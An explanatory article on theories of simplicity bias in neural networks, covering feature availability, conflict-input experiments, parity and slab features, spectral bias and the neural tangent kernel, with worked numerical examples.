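# Theoretical explanations of simplicity bias in neural networks

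## Two features that both fit every training label

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to compute simpler functions than others that fit the training data equally well. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes these numbers until the outputs match a set of examples. Usually, more than one function fits the examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that could tell swans from bears by colour or by shape and get most photographs right either way. When two cues both work, networks often learn to depend mostly on one, which tends to be the simpler one in some sense. Several competing theories try to explain why, and they define "simpler" differently.

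### Supervised training

In supervised training, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, the label. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the fixed formula that turns an input x and weights θ into an output f(x; θ), usually through layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. The objective, or loss L(θ), measures how badly the outputs match the labels. With squared error, for instance, an output of 0.3 where the label is 1 has a loss of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and L is the average loss over the examples.

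The learning rule starts from random weights and repeats one small step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Subtracting a small multiple of it, set by the learning rate η, moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation than using all of them but adds some noise to the updates.

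A researcher can record every weight and every gradient during training, but Simon and colleagues argue that the complexity of the process makes a theory hard to build. The ingredients interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions, so the end point is hard to predict even though the training rule is easy to write down. The loss also doesn't measure most of what one would like to know, because it depends only on the outputs for the training inputs. Two settings of the weights that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

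### Counting the functions that fit

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and they can reproduce almost any labelling of their training inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) count the functions that match every training label. With C possible labels and a set T of inputs left out of training, there are C^|T| such functions, which differ only on T. In their main test case, the inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits. They train on 64 and leave out 64, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than coin-flipping on the inputs left out. Trained networks do much better when the target function is simple, so something besides the labels must influence which function they learn.

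A preference among equally good fits can do this, even without a neural network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers data points that lie on a straight line and a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J of high order J. Many choices of coefficients give a curve that passes through every point, but most of these curves wiggle in between. If the loss includes a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1, the penalty grows steeply with the power j, and the straight line has the lowest total loss among the curves that fit. Wilson calls this kind of preference, which ranks the candidates without excluding any, a soft inductive bias. Neural networks behave as though they have such a preference even when nobody has added a penalty to the loss, and the theories have to explain where it comes from.

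Ordinary testing does not reveal which of the fitting functions a network has learned, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data. If colour and shape went together in training, they also go together in the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it could return many predictors with similar expected loss on the training distribution. This causes problems when those predictors behave differently on other data. Statisticians have a related concept, the Rashomon set, which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines as all the models whose expected loss is within some ε of a reference model's.

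### Features and conflict inputs

A feature is a function of the input that a network can use to predict the label, such as colour, shape or the product of some bits. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, treats a feature formally as a map from the input to a single number. When there are two classes, the sign of that number gives the predicted label. The feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples on which that prediction is correct. A label-perfect feature has a predictivity of 100% on the training set.

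A feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, can be measured from the data, but it does not determine whether a network will use the feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second quantity, availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Two features can both predict every training label and still differ greatly in availability. The statistics of the training set then give no reason to favour one over the other, so any consistent preference must come from the network or the way it learns.

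A conflict input is one on which two features that both fit every training label predict different labels. No training input can be a conflict input, since both features predict the correct label on all of them. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built datasets whose features agree during training and conflict at test time. In their illustration, colour, shape and size always vary together during training, so each alone identifies the class. A small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's prediction for it shows which feature the network relies on. A network's reliance on a feature is how closely its output follows that feature on conflict inputs.

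### The four-bit example

The smallest useful case of this kind has four bits as its input, x₁ to x₄, each valued +1 or −1. Of the sixteen possible inputs, training uses the eight on which

x₁x₂x₃x₄ = 1

and the label is x₁. A product of ±1 bits is their parity: it equals −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Multiply both sides of the condition by x₁, and since x₁² = 1 it becomes x₂x₃x₄ = x₁. The label therefore equals a single bit and also equals the parity of the other three. On the input (−1, −1, +1, +1), for example, both features give −1.

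The eight inputs outside the training set are the conflict inputs. The product of their four bits is −1, so x₂x₃x₄ = −x₁ and the two features always disagree. For example, given (+1, −1, +1, +1), a network that computes x₁ outputs +1 and a network that computes the parity x₂x₃x₄ outputs −1.

Among products of bits, only x₁ and the parity fit every training label. Every other product matches the label on only half of the training inputs. If we also allow functions that are not products, a function can fit the eight training labels and take either value on each of the eight conflict inputs, so 2⁸ = 256 functions fit. One of them follows x₁ on every conflict input, one follows the parity on every conflict input, and 70 follow x₁ on four conflict inputs and the parity on the other four. A learner with no bias, choosing uniformly at random among the 256, would choose x₁ with probability 1/256.

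Before a threshold turns it into a label, a network's output is a real number, so blends fit as well. For any number a, the function

f(x) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂x₃x₄

gives exactly the right answer on all the training inputs. On a conflict input it gives (2a − 1)x₁. With a = 0.6 the sign still follows x₁ everywhere, but the output has shrunk to a fifth of its usual size, which is a much narrower win than the sign alone would suggest.

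*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies similar problems. In one, the inputs have fifteen bits and training omits every input with x₀x₁x₂ = −1. Each of these three bits then equals the product of the other two, so the target x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ equals x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ on every training input. More generally, the paper explains that two functions that fit the training data can differ by any function multiplied by an expression that is zero on the training inputs. In the four-bit problem, that expression is 1 − x₁x₂x₃x₄, and adding −x₁ times it to x₁ gives x₂x₃x₄.

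### Measuring reliance

The direct way to measure a trained network's reliance on each feature is to run it on the eight conflict inputs and count how often its output follows x₁. If it does so on k of them, its reliance on x₁ is k/8 and its reliance on the parity is 1 − k/8. Hermann and colleagues use a version that also works when features are imperfect. They probe the network on a grid of all combinations of two feature values (900 in most of their experiments) and subtract the output's alignment with one feature from its alignment with the other, which gives a score from −1 to +1. They then subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier, because it may be correct to use both features to some extent when they are imperfect. For networks that fit the four-bit training set, the raw score is k/4 − 1, which is equivalent to the count.

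Shah and colleagues use a different method, called scrambling. They replace the values of one feature with values drawn at random from other examples, leave the rest of the input and the label unchanged, and measure accuracy again. With two equally common classes, if accuracy falls to 50% when one feature is scrambled and stays the same when everything else is, the network's decisions depend on that feature alone. The idea is older than the debate over simplicity bias. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) uses the term "model reliance" for the change in loss under such a replacement and links it to the measure of variable importance in random forests, an earlier kind of predictor.

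In the four-bit example, scrambling turns half of the inputs, on average, into conflict inputs, so the two methods must agree. Accuracy is 1 − k/16 after scrambling x₁ and 1/2 + k/16 after scrambling the other three bits together.

| Behaviour on conflict inputs | k | Accuracy, x₁ scrambled | Accuracy, x₂, x₃, x₄ scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows x₁ on all | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| follows x₂x₃x₄ on all | 0 | 100% | 50% |
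| follows each on half | 4 | 75% | 75% |

Counting the signs of the outputs doesn't show how narrowly x₁ outweighs x₂x₃x₄ in a blend such as a = 0.6. Abbe and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the coefficients of the learned function. Averaging the product of the output and x₁ over all sixteen inputs gives a, and doing the same with x₂x₃x₄ gives 1 − a.

A network's preference between features is harder to measure with photographs. The standard conflict test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Its score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also find that the two cues in these images are often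 not equally recognizable, in which case a network's apparent preference may come from how the image was made.

Suppressing one cue in an ordinary photograph avoids the forced choice. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed away texture and found that a standard image network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. However, shuffling may destroy more of what identifies the object than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage by using a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements to estimate how much each distortion reduced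 the differences between categories. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. At matched damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from warping shape, which reverses the earlier conclusion. This result is unlikely to settle the question, because the matching is only as good as the handcrafted measurements. The problem doesn't arise when the features are bits, because scrambling x₁ removes all the information in x₁ and nothing else.

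### What "simple" can mean

Paren notes that there is no agreed definition of a simple feature. The theories draw on five:

- Few linear pieces: the boundary between the classes needs few straight segments, the measure that Shah and colleagues use.
- Low frequency: the output changes slowly as the input changes.
- Short description: few bits are enough to specify the function, as in Mingard and colleagues and in Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.
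- Large volume of weights: a large share of the possible weight settings compute the function, a property that Scimeca and colleagues examine.
- Quick to learn: training picks the feature up after few steps.

Some of these measures need no experiment for the four bits. A single hyperplane separates x₁ = +1 from x₁ = −1, but no single hyperplane separates the two values of x₂x₃x₄. Of the four possible single-bit flips, one changes x₁ and three change the parity x₂x₃x₄. Volume and speed are harder because they have to be calculated or measured for a particular architecture and, for speed, a particular learning rule.

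If "simple" means whatever the network turned out to use, then simplicity bias is true by definition and explains nothing. Every account must therefore let someone who knows the data, the architecture and the training procedure predict, before training, which feature the network will follow on the conflict inputs. Predicting x₁ in the four-bit example is easy, because many of the definitions favour it. It would be much harder to predict the value of a, or to describe a change to the data or the training that makes the network follow the parity instead.

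## Which feature networks use in controlled experiments

Most of the evidence on which features networks use comes from synthetic datasets, where researchers can choose the features and set how often each one agrees with the label. Nobody can list all the features of an ordinary photograph or count how often each one agrees with its label. In experiments on synthetic data, networks usually rely mainly on the easier feature, sometimes even when it predicts the label less well. How much they rely on it varies considerably, and a theory of simplicity bias has to explain that variation too.

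### Linear and slab features

Shah and colleagues gave each input 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. The first coordinate is linear. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab", in which the two classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. A k-slab needs k − 1 linear pieces, and this count measures its complexity. They also rotated the data at random so that no single input of the network carried a feature by itself.

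After training, they scrambled features and scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 when the output ranks every example of one class above every example of the other and about 0.5 when the ranking is random. Scrambling the linear coordinate lowered the score to about 0.5 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Scrambling all 49 slabs left it at 1.00. It also barely changed the real-valued outputs of the networks for which they plotted them, so the slabs did not contribute even slightly to those outputs. In the four-bit example, this would correspond to *a* being very close to 1.

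The networks could learn the slabs. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs alone. When the linear coordinate was present, the network followed only that coordinate, even with 249 slabs and 2,000 hidden units.

This result also counts against a natural explanation, that networks learn the boundary farthest from the training data. A classifier that averaged all d features would have a boundary at a distance of order √d from the data, much farther than the linear coordinate alone allows. The networks had the capacity to represent such a boundary but did not learn it.

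Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appears with a car, and a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Scrambling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while scrambling the vehicles left it at 1.00. This comparison is slightly less clean than the one with slabs, because the vehicles are a little less useful by themselves. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy using only the vehicles.

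A later thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), found a way to make networks use the vehicles. It trains a network, records the directions in which its weight matrices are strongest (their top singular vectors), and then trains again while removing those directions from every gradient. Because this blocked the easier feature, the network learned the harder one. The method failed on larger image networks, so the thesis used a related method for those.

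Shah and colleagues repeated the slab experiment with three optimizers, four activation functions, dropout (switching off random units during training), a penalty on large weights, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. The network relied on the linear coordinate every time. The result changed when they started with a network that already classified perfectly by 7-slabs and continued training it on data that included a linear coordinate. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate, although it had few errors left to correct. When they first mixed its weights half and half with random ones, it ended up relying on the linear coordinate alone.

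When they also trained networks on data in which every coordinate was a 5-slab, different runs relied on different coordinates. The number of linear pieces therefore predicts the choice between an easy and a hard feature, but not the choice between equally complex ones, which seems to depend on the random starting weights.

### Why the linear coordinate wins in a small network

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input has d coordinates:

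x₁ = y,  x₂ = ε(y + 1)/2,  x₃, …, x_d = random noise

where ε is +1 or −1 at random. The first coordinate is linear. The second is a 3-slab: it is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other. The network has h hidden units with fixed output weights of ±1/√h, and training adjusts only the weights that lead into them. Each unit outputs its weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU).

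Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is positive until the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. While the loss is positive on every example, each training step moves a hidden unit's weights along the average of y·x over the examples on which the unit is active. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so every example moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab, y·x₂ is ε in one class and 0 in the other, and the contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly proportional to the slab weight, which starts out tiny.

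The weight on x₁ therefore grows steadily to about 2/√h, while the weight on x₂ stays smaller by a factor of at least about √d. By then the outputs are close to the size needed to make the loss small, so almost no error remains from which the network could learn the slab.

The theorem covers only the case of one hidden layer, one complex feature, small initial weights and a large d. But the same cancellation occurs in the four-bit example. The product of the label and x₁ averages 1 over the eight training inputs, while the product of the label and any one of x₂, x₃ or x₄ averages 0. Training therefore starts with a direct push towards x₁ and none towards the competing feature.

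### Features that an untrained network already exposes

Counting linear pieces works for slabs, but nobody knows how to do it for colour or texture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a measure that needs no formula for the feature. They passed images through a network with random weights and trained a linear classifier to recover the feature from the network's internal activations. The classifier's accuracy is the feature's decodability.

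In one set of experiments, researchers used images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of these features always went together, so that either one could predict every label. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two were paired. In AlexNet, the other feature in the pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, although it also predicted every label.

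Decodability before training is useful because it can be used to predict which feature a network will use. However, the test covered only two pairs of features, and a random guess would get both right one time in four. Decodability after training is also not the same as reliance, since a feature can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

### Trading accuracy for ease

A stronger test of simplicity bias makes the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative on 10% of examples, so the best threshold on it was 95% accurate. They paired it with 49 7-slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly, so a network could reach 100% accuracy by learning any one of them. They trained on 40,000 examples and searched 180 combinations of training settings for each network size. The best networks scored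 between 94% and 95% on test data, and scrambling the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50%.

The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training data correctly. Using only the linear coordinate gives 95% accuracy, which leaves about 2,000 of the 40,000 examples wrong, so the networks must have memorized most of these exceptions instead of learning a feature that would have explained them.

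Hermann and Lampinen found a less extreme trade-off. Their inputs had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard, parity-type feature that needs a hidden layer. The hard feature agreed with the label on 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy one's agreement from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one feature, they made the other uninformative at test time. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied on the hard feature when the easy one matched the label only half the time. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it, and at 80% it already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, which was still more predictive.

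### Amplitude and size

In these experiments the harder feature is also a different kind of function. Hermann and colleagues removed this difference by making both features linear and varying only how strongly each one appears in the input:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here z_s and z_c are the values of the two features, w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional input, and the amplitudes α_s and α_c set the features' availability. The two features have the same number of linear pieces. But when both predicted the label 90% of the time, an eight-layer network relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. When the ratio of the amplitudes was high enough (the experiments went up to 64 to 1), the network relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. In one example, the network relied on the more available feature more than the optimal classifier did, by 0.53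 on the scale from −1 to +1.

The bias grew with depth and nearly disappeared when the network had no nonlinear activation function. The paper also proves this contrast using a kernel approximation to wide networks. A simpler reason to expect little bias in linear networks is that, with the squared error used in these experiments, a linear model has only one best-fitting function on such data, and rescaling a feature does not change it. Amplitude can therefore affect only how fast the model reaches that function. A nonlinear network can fit the same examples with many different functions, so availability can affect which one it learns.

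In images, an object's size seems to act like amplitude. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and enlarged the circle by a factor of up to five. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger object, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when the larger object was less predictive. They also used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird indicated the correct label in 99% of training examples. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with a mismatched background fell by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, deleting parts of the background or turning it grey raised accuracy.

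This notion of availability is not circular, because the experimenter sets amplitude and size before training. It also suggests that multiplying x₁ by a small constant could make a network follow the parity in the four-bit example. Both features would still fit every label, and x₁ would still be simpler by the count of linear pieces, but it would be less available. None of these experiments shows how small the constant would have to be.

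### Parities of different lengths

Paren uses features closer to the four-bit example. Each one is the parity of about half the bits in a block of d bits, and the network has to learn which half. A larger d makes the feature less available. Paren sets each feature's predictivity separately by making the feature uninformative on some examples. It compares a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, with a small Transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

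Both networks could learn quite long parities when there was nothing else to learn. From 8,000 examples, each reliably learned a 16-bit feature, although there are 65,536 possible strings of 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the MLP managed 22 bits. The Transformer did worse with more data unless it also had more training steps, as its results on an 18-bit parity show:

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
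|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 1.000 |

With 2,400 examples, the Transformer memorized the data. With 80,000, it could not fit them in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000. A network that ignores a complex feature may therefore not have been trained for long enough. (At 8,000 examples both schedules amount to 10,000 steps, so the gap between 0.757 and 0.705 roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.)

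Paren then put two features in the same dataset. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%, while the other had between 6 and 12 bits and a predictivity between 50% and 100%. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination. This is the clearest exception to the pattern in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where networks relied on the easier feature even though it was less accurate.

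Networks did worse when a strong feature competed with several weak ones. Paren combined five features with a predictivity of 60% with one feature of up to 14 bits that predicted the label perfectly. After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. The easiest weak features did the least harm. When they had only 2 bits each, both networks could use a strong feature of up to 12 bits. One would expect the reverse if features simply competed on availability. A possible reason is that longer weak features contain more random bits, which make the examples easier to tell apart and memorize.

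When every batch contained new examples, which made memorizing impossible, the MLP improved in every case. The Transformer often got worse and in some cases learned nothing.

The hardest dataset had five features, and the less available a feature was, the more predictive it was. Wherever a more predictive feature failed, the less predictive ones failed too, so a network had to learn the least available feature or memorize the examples on which the easier ones failed. A small Transformer reached about 78% accuracy from 8,000 examples, well above any MLP, because nearly all the MLPs overfitted. With more data, the MLPs overtook it. Paren concludes that Transformers handle noise better than MLPs but long features worse. The Transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularization, which may explain some of these results.

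### Noise that favours a simpler function

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. They measured the complexity of a function on bits by its sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change its value. In the four-bit example, x₁ has a sensitivity of 1 and the parity has a sensitivity of 3.

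The networks trained on inputs in which each bit had flipped with probability p, while the labels still belonged to the original strings. The goal was to recover the original function f. The best guess for a corrupted string depends on the labels of the strings near it, so the best predictor on noisy inputs tends to smooth out isolated exceptions and be simpler than f. For a random function of n bits, the average sensitivity of f is n/2. For large n, that of the best predictor on noisy inputs is about

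(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

which comes to 0.43n when 10% of the bits flip and 0.24n when 30% do.

The best predictor on noisy inputs is f itself when f is a parity or a majority vote among an odd number of bits. Transformers did well on these functions. Peters and colleagues trained each architecture 300 times per setting on majority votes, and the median Transformer beat the best LSTM even at modest noise. They then tried 3,200 random functions that each depended on only a few bits. Transformers mostly failed to recover f in these cases, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

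This failure alone does not show a simplicity bias, because the simpler function also had the lower loss. So the researchers picked a function f for which a much less sensitive function was almost exactly as accurate on the noisy data. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, while LSTMs learned neither and memorized the training examples. Adding a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity allowed Transformers to learn f, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. This shows that Transformers can learn f. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity guides what they learn in ordinary training, because any strong enough reward for a property of f could have the same effect.

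### When one feature takes over and when features mix

Reliance on a single feature is easiest to understand when that feature can bring the loss almost to zero by itself, as in the theorem, because learning the other feature would then barely reduce the loss. An imperfect feature leaves errors, which the network can remove either by learning the harder feature or by memorizing the exceptions. Which is easier may depend on the amount of data. The linear coordinate in Shah and colleagues' handicapped dataset left about 2,000 exceptions, and the networks memorized most of them. In Paren's two-feature datasets, a feature with a predictivity of 85% leaves about 12,000 exceptions among 80,000 examples, and the networks learned the better feature. Marty and colleagues use an argument about compression to predict a similar shift from simple to complex features as the amount of data grows.

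This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different features and training procedures. It also does not fit Hermann and Lampinen's results with bits very well. A network should be able to memorize the exceptions among 256 examples easily, yet their network relied partly on both features.

Some of the apparent mixing may come from averaging. If half of the runs rely entirely on one feature and half on the other, the mean reliance looks like an even mix, although no network uses both features. Something similar happened with the equally simple 5-slabs, where different runs relied on different coordinates. Hermann and Lampinen drew straight lines through five runs per condition, which makes a shift look gradual even if individual networks switch abruptly. The 0.53 in Hermann and colleagues' example is better evidence of partial reliance because it comes from a single network.

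Architecture matters only in some comparisons. Four different image networks all made no use of the vehicles in Shah and colleagues' images. But removing the nonlinearity nearly eliminated the effect of amplitude, and adding depth strengthened it. Transformers also learned a low-sensitivity function where LSTMs memorized. A ranking of functions by complexity cannot explain these differences if it ignores the architecture.

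## Spectral bias: why low frequencies are learned first

Networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. This tendency is called spectral bias or the frequency principle, and "simple" here means low in frequency. For very wide networks, the theory also predicts how fast training removes each part of the error.

### The frequency of a function

Between x = 0 and x = 2π, sin x completes one wave and sin 5x completes five, so their frequencies are 1 and 5. Moving x from 0 to 0.3 raises sin x from 0 to 0.30 but raises sin 5x from 0 to almost 1. Fourier analysis writes almost any function as a sum of such waves, each with its own amplitude. In a low-frequency function, the low-frequency waves have most of the amplitude. Sudden jumps and frequent changes of direction require high-frequency waves. The alternating 5-slabs in Shah and colleagues'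 datasets therefore need higher frequencies than the linear coordinate.

Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which is how fast the network's output changes as the brightness of the pixels changes. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from image frequency, which is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A blank wall has an image frequency of zero, while a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. A network could rely on a very fine texture and still have a low response frequency if its output rose gradually as the texture became stronger. Spectral bias therefore does not by itself predict that networks prefer shape to texture.

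When the inputs are bits, parities replace sine waves. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the number of bits in a parity acts as its frequency. For a single parity, this frequency equals the sensitivity that Peters and colleagues use, so in the four-bit example x₁ has frequency 1 and x₂x₃x₄ has frequency 3. The weights a and 1 − a of a blend are its Fourier coefficients.

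### The first experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50, using 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every 100 steps, they computed the amplitude of each wave in the network's output and divided it by the amplitude in the target. The low frequencies reached their target amplitudes first. This also happened when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, although the high frequencies then accounted for most of the loss.

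In one experiment, shifting the weights of a trained network in random directions degraded the high-frequency parts of its output much more than the low-frequency parts. This suggests that fewer weight settings can express the high-frequency parts.

In a further experiment, researchers added a wave as noise to the labels of handwritten digits from two classes. Low-frequency waves hurt performance on clean held-out data because the network fitted them along with the true labels. High-frequency waves did little damage to the best score reached during training, because the network fitted the true labels first. Its error on clean data fell to a minimum, then rose as it began to fit the noise. Stopping training early can therefore help when the noise has a higher frequency than the true labels.

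Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) independently found the same order in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* and named it the frequency principle. A 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues illustrates it with the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, whose three parts the network learned in that order. The paper also tests the principle on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixels would take too much computation, so one test took the transform along a single direction in the space of images. Another split the labels into a smooth part, obtained by averaging over similar images, and a remainder. In both tests, the relative error in the low-frequency part fell faster, including in VGG16, a standard image network.

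This order depends on the method as well as the task. Xu and colleagues also solved a differential equation with both a network and the Jacobi method, a classical way of repeatedly correcting an approximate solution. The network removed the low-frequency errors first, whereas the Jacobi method started with the high-frequency ones.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A single measure of overall frequency is therefore a poor guide to which function will generalize.

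### Parities and their low-frequency aliases

Xu and colleagues use spectral bias to explain why networks often generalize badly on parities. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, chosen at random and each labelled with the parity of all its bits. The full parity function has no low-frequency part, but the 200 labels do because of aliasing, in which a sparse sample of a fast wave can look like a slow one. The network fitted these false low-frequency parts first, and its outputs on the other strings had the wrong frequencies almost everywhere.

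The four-bit example is an extreme case of aliasing, because a function of frequency 3 and a function of frequency 1 agree on every training input. If spectral bias means a preference for low frequencies among functions that fit the training data, it predicts that the network will follow x₁ on the conflict inputs. The experiments with sine waves support a narrower claim about the order in which a network learns components that differ on the training inputs.

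### The neural tangent kernel

The mechanism is clearest if one asks how a training step aimed at one input changes the output at another. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the output f(x) with respect to each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

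It is large when the same weight changes raise the output at both inputs, and zero when a small step that corrects the output at x′ leaves the output at x unchanged.

Suppose there are n training inputs x_j with labels y_j, and call the error on each one r_j = f(x_j) − y_j. (Here the subscript numbers the inputs, not the bits of one input.) Take half the mean squared error as the loss:

L = (1/2n) Σ_j r_j²

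For a small learning rate η, one can treat the number of steps t as continuous. Gradient descent then moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −η ∇L = −(η/n) Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j)

The output at a training input x_i changes at the rate ∇f(x_i) · dθ/dt. The labels stay fixed, so the error changes at the same rate:

dr_i/dt = −(η/n) Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j

Each error therefore changes at a rate that depends on all the others, weighted by the kernel. This equation holds for a network of any width, but it is hard to solve because the kernel changes along with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel no longer depends on the random initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training, which removes the difficulty. Roughly, the kernel stays constant because the change is spread across so many weights that each one barely moves, so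 the slopes barely change.

With a constant kernel, the equation is linear. Let M be the n-by-n table with entries K(x_i, x_j)/n. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of errors across the training inputs that keeps its shape when multiplied by M and is only rescaled, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Because M is symmetric, any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. If c_i is the amount of pattern i in the current errors, then

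dc_i/dt = −ηλ_i c_i, and so c_i(t) = c_i(0) exp(−ηλ_i t)

Each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate, independently of the others. Removing 95% of pattern i takes about 3/(ηλ_i) steps, so a pattern with an eigenvalue one tenth as large takes ten times as long. With many training inputs, the patterns approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are defined on all inputs.

### A case with two eigenvalues

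If two nearby inputs, u and v, have K(u, u) = K(v, v) = 1.1 and K(u, v) = 0.9, dividing by n = 2 gives 0.55 on the diagonal of M and 0.45 off it. The eigenvector with equal errors on both inputs has eigenvalue 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, and the one with opposite errors has eigenvalue 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

Let the labels be 3 at u and 1 at v. They have a common part of 2, and a difference part that adds 1 at u and subtracts 1 at v. If the network starts with outputs of zero and the learning rate is 0.1, training proceeds as follows:

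| Steps | Common part still missing | Difference part still missing | Output at u | Output at v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 5% | 74% | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 2.63 | 1.37 |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 2.95 | 1.05 |

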